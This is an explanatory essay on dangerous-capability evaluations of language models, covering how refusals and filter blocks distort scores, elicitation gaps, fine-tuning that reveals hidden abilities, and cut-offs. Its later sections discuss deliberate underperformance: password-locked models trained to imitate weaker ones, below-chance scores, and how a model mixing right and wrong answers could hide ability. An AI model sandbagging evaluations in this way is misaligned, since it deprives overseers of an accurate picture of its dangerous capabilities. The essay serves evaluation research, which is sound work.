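How refusals are counted affects whether Astra crosses the threshold on only one of the four tests, which covers tacit knowledge, the kind people usually pick up through hands-on work. Astra answered 38 of that test's 60 four-option questions correctly and refused 16, which the adjusted score counts as correct. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to get ten of those 16 right. Guessing would have given it about four, for a total of 70%. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered, so it could plausibly have got ten, but the scores do not show that it would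 have.

OpenAI treats this test as above the threshold, a reasonable precaution when underestimating a dangerous ability could do serious harm. But the adjusted score is a poor measure of progress because a model can raise it by refusing more often. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's high refusal rate, rather than greater ability, explains most of the large increases in some of its scores.

Mixing the two kinds of score can also mislead readers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the chart for the tacit knowledge test shows GPT-5.4's score without an adjustment for refusals. OpenAI explains in the text that this is why the score looks low. GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as correct. The best new model scored 84.1% with refusals taken into account. A reader who looked only at the chart might see a 19-point improvement, although the comparable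 scores differ by only 0.3 points.

The terms are also easy to confuse. Astra's card includes both SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave refusals out, and OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" scores, which count them as correct. The two methods differ by only four points on the tacit knowledge test, but by almost 20 in the example of 100 questions.

For tests of the most severe biological risks, OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only model because it has trained its released models to refuse many of the relevant tasks. Using this model is closer to what Bowen and colleagues propose than counting refusals as correct, which gives only an upper limit on what the model could do before mitigations.

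Anthropic relies more on helpful-only models, and its discussion of the automated biology tests for Mythos 5.1 gives one score per task without a refusal rate. It is also not entirely clear which version produced each result, because Anthropic writes that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only copy, but its summary of the risk evaluations describes all of the evaluations as tests of the final model.

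For another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic did report results for both the helpful-only version and the fully trained one, in a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign on its own, which is evidence of limited ability that does not depend on the refusal.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by filters

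A test question may go unanswered for reasons other than the model's own refusal. OpenAI lists trained refusals separately from system-level classifiers, programs that look for dangerous content and can block it. Some of GPT-5.6's classifiers monitor the model's activations and can stop a reply partway through. An evaluator who sees only the final text might mistake a blocked reply for a refusal, a technical fault or a poor answer.

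Anthropic's filters can cause a "fallback" when a user asks Claude Fable 5 a biology question, switching the user to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced these fallbacks by about 85%. A test run through the product could therefore give different scores before and after the update, even if Fable 5 itself had not changed. Some of the graded answers would also have come from the less capable model.

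| Cause | What the evaluator may see | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A reply that declines, sometimes with a partial answer | The refusal and a grade for any content |
| Filter on the request or reply | An error, a stock message or no reply | A block, with no grade |
| Filter that acts during the reply | An answer that breaks off | A block, with the partial text kept |
| Fallback to another model | An ordinary answer, perhaps a weaker one | The model that wrote it |

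The distinction matters because a developer can change or remove a filter without retraining the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their external safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers to approved users, might fully answer a biology question that Fable 5.1's safeguards block. Mythos 5.1 still has trained refusals, so removing the filters does not produce a helpful-only model.

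Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, but only GPT-5.4's figure included blocks by filters. SecureBio therefore drew no firm conclusion about how accurately the checkpoint would refuse once released.

The evaluator should switch off the filters when testing ability, if the developer allows it, and leave them on when testing what users can obtain. If the evaluator cannot switch them off, they should report the number of filter blocks separately from the number of model refusals.

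### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated tests of language models, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover how to choose and run tests and how to analyse and report the results. The announcement does not mention refusals.

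The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more specific advice in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document that builds on the NIST draft. The network includes the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and seven other members. It advises evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. If they tried to get around the safeguards, they should also record their methods and the effects.

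An evaluator measuring the most a model can do may change the prompt to reduce refusals. The network recommends developing the prompt on one set of questions, using a separate set for the final result, and documenting every change. Otherwise the evaluator might choose wording that happens to suit the final questions and overestimate the model's ability.

The network also advises evaluators to read transcripts for subtle refusals. In a large test, they can search for typical refusal phrases or have another language model classify the replies, with people checking a sample of its labels. For the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, a phrase search alone would find the refusals but miss the partial solutions that followed them. The network acknowledges that there is no robust way to prevent unintended refusals.

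The document gives little guidance on handling refusals once the evaluator has found them. It does not say whether to count them as wrong, leave them out or report a range, and it treats interpreting results and testing refusal behaviour as outside its scope. Its definition of a refusal also does not distinguish between a model declining and a filter blocking.

An evaluator can avoid choosing one way of treating refusals by publishing how many replies were right, wrong, refused and blocked, and listing separately any credit earned by refused replies. For Astra's test of tacit knowledge, the published percentages imply 38 right answers, six wrong ones and 16 refusals or partial answers that earned no credit. Readers could use those three numbers to calculate the raw score, the refusal-corrected score and the full range from 63% to 90%.

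## Deciding what a low score shows about capability

A model can answer every question on a dangerous-capability test and still score well below what it could achieve. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's measured performance and what it could achieve with better prompting, tools or training. Evaluators don't know what the model could achieve, so they can only estimate the gap by trying to raise the score.

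A model can score below its capability for three reasons. Its commitment threshold may be too high, so that it declines, says "no" or waits when it has enough evidence to act. The answer format may lower its score, for example by allowing only a bare answer to a problem that takes several steps. And some abilities appear only with tools, more computation or further training. Correcting the threshold should move the criterion and leave d′ roughly unchanged, whereas improving the format or adding tools, computation or training should raise the measured d′.

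A model can have more than one of these problems. Fitting a threshold closed most of the gap for the 0.6B model that answered YES to every logic problem, but the model gained the last nine points only when it could reason before answering.

### What each step addresses

| Step | Part of the gap it mainly addresses | Evidence that it did so |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in the prompt | Threshold | The model answers more often and d′ barely changes |
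| Worked examples | Threshold or format | Examples with random answers help as much as correct ones |
| Forced choice | Threshold, and the demands of writing an answer | The yes/no d′ predicts the forced-choice score |
| Helpful-only version | Threshold for complying | The two versions score alike on questions both answer |
| Fine-tuning | Any of the three | The controls described below |
| Agent software | Tools and computation | The score falls when the evaluator removes a tool or cuts the number of steps |

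Models lost accuracy when an unnecessary tool was available, and telling them the tool was optional recovered most of the loss. Worked examples are harder to interpret than this kind of permission because they can change the threshold for committing to an answer, show the format and teach something about the subject all at once.

Agent software lets a model call tools and work through a task in steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models running in a basic agent with models running in the best agent software from outside developers. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. The difference has since narrowed, possibly because the best scores are approaching the maximum.

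Extra attempts are another form of computation. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. That figure is realistic if the user can recognise a correct solution, as with a program that either runs or crashes. On a four-option question, however, blind guessing would produce the right answer at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time.

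The number of attempts a model gets can change its score a lot. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score allowing the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

### Two documented gaps

The best-known gap comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests that Meta released in 2024. In one part, models had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

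Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, noticed that the test gave the model a program's source code and required an answer with no accompanying reasoning. In their own setup, they let models reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores in their repeat of the original test and in their own setup.

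| Setup | One attempt | Ten attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra attempts with the original prompt produced only partial solutions, so most of the gap came from the format and the lack of tools. Glazunov and Brand changed both at once, which leaves the size of each effect unknown.

The weaker models show how easily an evaluator could misread such a result. With twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the original prompt and 0.21 with the tools, which might suggest it lacked the ability. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 with the tools, but 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, which the original prompt hadn't mentioned.

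Better elicitation can also raise a score by exploiting flaws in the test. On a second set of problems, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but some of the programs had an unintended and much easier solution. When that solution was removed, its best score was 0.55. The perfect score on buffer overflows also did not show that the model was dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers.

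The second gap concerns RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A score of 0 means the model matched a solution it was given, and 1 means it matched a human expert's. On four of the tasks, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic got 0.21 from the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 from its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. The two organisations' scores for the older model differed by 0.30, about ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

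Anthropic reports a score of 0.2386 for the newer model in its system card, but cautions that its results are not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed. Part of the gap may therefore come from the infrastructure or the scoring. Stein-Perlman's explanation is that Anthropic was worse at eliciting the model's ability, which is plausible but unproven.

Both cases are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which scores METR's later runs as pass or fail, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a success rate of 0.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 0.97. Newer tests still have the same problem. In a 2026 test of RNA sequence design, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to two hours for tool calls and a million tokens. Running such a test with several budgets would show whether the score was still rising at the limit.

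Developers can also train a version of a model for one dangerous task, to see how capable it can become at that task. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argued that companies mostly did not test such versions. Only OpenAI had committed to testing them, and the public evidence that it had done so was limited.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

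Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a chosen set of examples, is the hardest step to interpret. If fine-tuning raises a model's score on hazardous questions from 30% to 70%, the model may already have had the knowledge, or it may have learned it from the examples.

Whether an ability is hidden or missing affects who could repeat the result. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability may take little data or computation to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. If the model lacks the ability, someone must supply the missing information. Both cases matter if the likely attacker has that information and can fine-tune the model.

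Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line at what a model can practically produce within a fixed budget. Training reveals an ability if it makes such replies more likely, and creates one if it brings new replies within reach. For reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point, their analysis gives the odds of reply a against reply b after training:

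new odds = old odds × exp((R_a − R_b)/β)

Suppose a model produces a correct solution once in 1,000 samples, and training gives that solution a reward of 1 and every other reply a reward of 0. The parameter β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With a β of 0.1, training would multiply the solution's odds by about 22,000, and it would appear in about 96% of replies. The model could already produce the solution before training, even though the increase would look like a new ability.

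An evaluator can look for such solutions by sampling the original model many times. About 3,000 samples would give a 95% chance of seeing this one. The method suits long programs or proofs, which a model is unlikely to get right by luck, but is useless for multiple choice. The dividing line also depends on the sampling budget, so the evaluator has to state how many samples counted as practical.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well fine-tuning recovers abilities they knew a model had. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they fine-tuned the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice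 questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter conveys much less information than a full solution.

Training on one type of problem usually restored performance on others too, even when each type had its own password. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) also found that fine-tuning made only small changes to a relevant ability that a model already had.

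These experiments show that hidden abilities can return quickly. Before attributing a quick gain to a hidden ability, an evaluator also needs to know that models without it do not improve as fast. Hiding abilities behind a password may also make them unusually easy to recover. In a small-scale test, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

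Failed fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level the password would have unlocked. Reinforcement learning did poorly on maths when the locked model's own attempts included no good solutions to reward.

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training examples. Their excess description length (EDL) is:

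EDL = (sum of the losses on each example before the model trains on it) − n × (final loss on test items)

n is the number of training examples, and the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's probabilities. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 25% has a loss of 2 bits. Suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions, and both go from a loss of 2 bits to 0.5. The first reaches 0.5 after five questions, so its EDL is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 1.25 bits, so its EDL is 100 × 0.75 = 75 bits. The training supplied far more information to the second model, which suggests teaching.

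A low EDL is informative only if the score has risen, because training on random labels also gives an EDL near 0. EDL depends on the training method too. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and simplified examples rather than experiments on language models. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, since a model may learn the required format in the first few examples.

An evaluator can get similar evidence from simpler controls.

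| Control | If training revealed the ability | If training taught it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small training sets | Most of the gain comes from a few examples | The gain grows with the number of examples | A few examples can teach the format |
| Held-out item types | The gain extends to subjects absent from the training set | The gain stays close to the training items | A newly learned method can transfer too |
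| The same training on a weaker model | The weaker model gains little | The weaker model gains as well | The weaker model may just learn more slowly |

Suppose a model scores 30% on four-option chemistry questions, and 65% after training on eight biology questions with correct answers. Training it on the same eight questions with random answers raises its score to 40%, and training a weaker model on the correct answers raises that model's score from 28% to 37%. About ten points of the first model's gain probably come from learning the format. Eight biology questions could hardly have taught it that much chemistry, so the other 25 points are good evidence of knowledge it already had.

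### How papers describe elicitation

Readers can judge a low score only if they know how the researchers obtained it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract the details from the full text where they could get it (4,766 papers) and otherwise from the abstract.

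| Detail | Share of full texts that reported it, where it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

Only 2.2% of abstracts on models with a reasoning mode mentioned whether it was on. Yet 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested.

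The median paper's best model was also 10.45 points behind the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is uncertain because most papers gave no test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

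The audit does not show that the papers' conclusions were wrong, since nobody repeated the tests with newer models or better settings. Papers with negative conclusions did not use significantly weaker models than papers with positive ones. But when a paper reports a low score and doesn't mention tools or reasoning, a reader usually can't tell how large the elicitation gap might be.

### Scores below chance

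A score reliably below chance differs from other low scores because a model with no relevant information would not produce it. Neuropsychologists use this principle to detect feigned memory loss. They show a person a series of pictures, then present each one beside a new picture and ask which is familiar. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so a person who gets far fewer right must have recognised some of the pictures and avoided them.

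Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 two-option questions right. Guessing would give an average of 50 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 35 is three standard deviations below chance. The exact binomial probability of getting 35 or fewer right by guessing is 0.0018. The forced-choice formula converts the score to a d′ of −0.54, and reversing every answer would raise the score to 65%.

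The score also gives a rough estimate of how many questions the model is able to answer. If it got all of those wrong and guessed on the rest, its 35 right answers are the half of its guesses that were correct. It therefore guessed on 70 questions and was able to answer the other 30. It may be able to answer more than 30 if it got some of those questions right.

The calculation assumes 100 independent questions. If the test instead had 20 questions in five wordings each, and the model answered all five wordings of a question the same way, its score would amount to 7 out of 20. A guessing model would score 7 or lower 13% of the time. Running more tests also makes a low score more likely by chance. Over 100 tests of 100 independent questions each, a guessing model would have about a 16% chance of scoring 35 or lower at least once.

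When a person scores below chance, examiners may take it as strong evidence that the person answered wrongly on purpose. A model can score below chance for simpler reasons, such as swapped answer letters, misleading cues or an error in the answer key. It may also be underperforming deliberately, but the score alone cannot establish that. A score near 50% does not rule out hidden ability either, because a model could deliberately mix right and wrong answers.

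### The evaluator's own criterion

The evaluator is also a detector, with dangerous models as the signal and safe ones as the noise. Calling a dangerous model safe is a miss, and calling a safe model dangerous is a false alarm. A miss could contribute to an attack, while a false alarm might delay a useful product or lead to unnecessary restrictions. The formula for the optimal criterion applies here too.

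Suppose safe models average 40% on a test and dangerous ones 60%, both with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the test has a d′ of 2. Suppose also that one model in ten is dangerous. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 9 and the best criterion is (ln 9)/2 = 1.10, which puts the cut-off at 61%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 9/50 = 0.18, and the cut-off falls to about 41%.

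| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cut-off | Dangerous models called safe | Safe models called dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 61% | 54% | 2% |
| 50 times as high | 41% | 3% | 44% |

Even a well-chosen cut-off works badly when elicitation is poor. If the test format lowers the dangerous models' average to 45% and leaves the safe models' at 40%, the 41% cut-off will miss about 36% of the dangerous ones. The test's d′ is then only 0.5, and the best cut-off, with missed dangerous models and false alarms weighted as before, would be about 8%. Nearly every model would score above that, so the evaluator could hardly ever declare one safe. Better elicitation would help more than any change in the cut-off.

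An evaluator can also use two cut-offs. On a set of virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50% to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for concern, and a score above 80% to indicate that it had. A score in between was a reason for more testing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%.

Sampling error matters most near a cut-off. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could remove near-duplicate entries from a file, with a threshold of success in 20% of trials. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13%), which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 30%, so the result does not show that the true rate was below 20%, even before considering whether better elicitation could have raised it.

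Companies rarely explain how the harm from each of the two errors determines their cut-offs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance for risk, outsiders can't check whether a cut-off is too lenient or whether a company has relaxed it after seeing a result.
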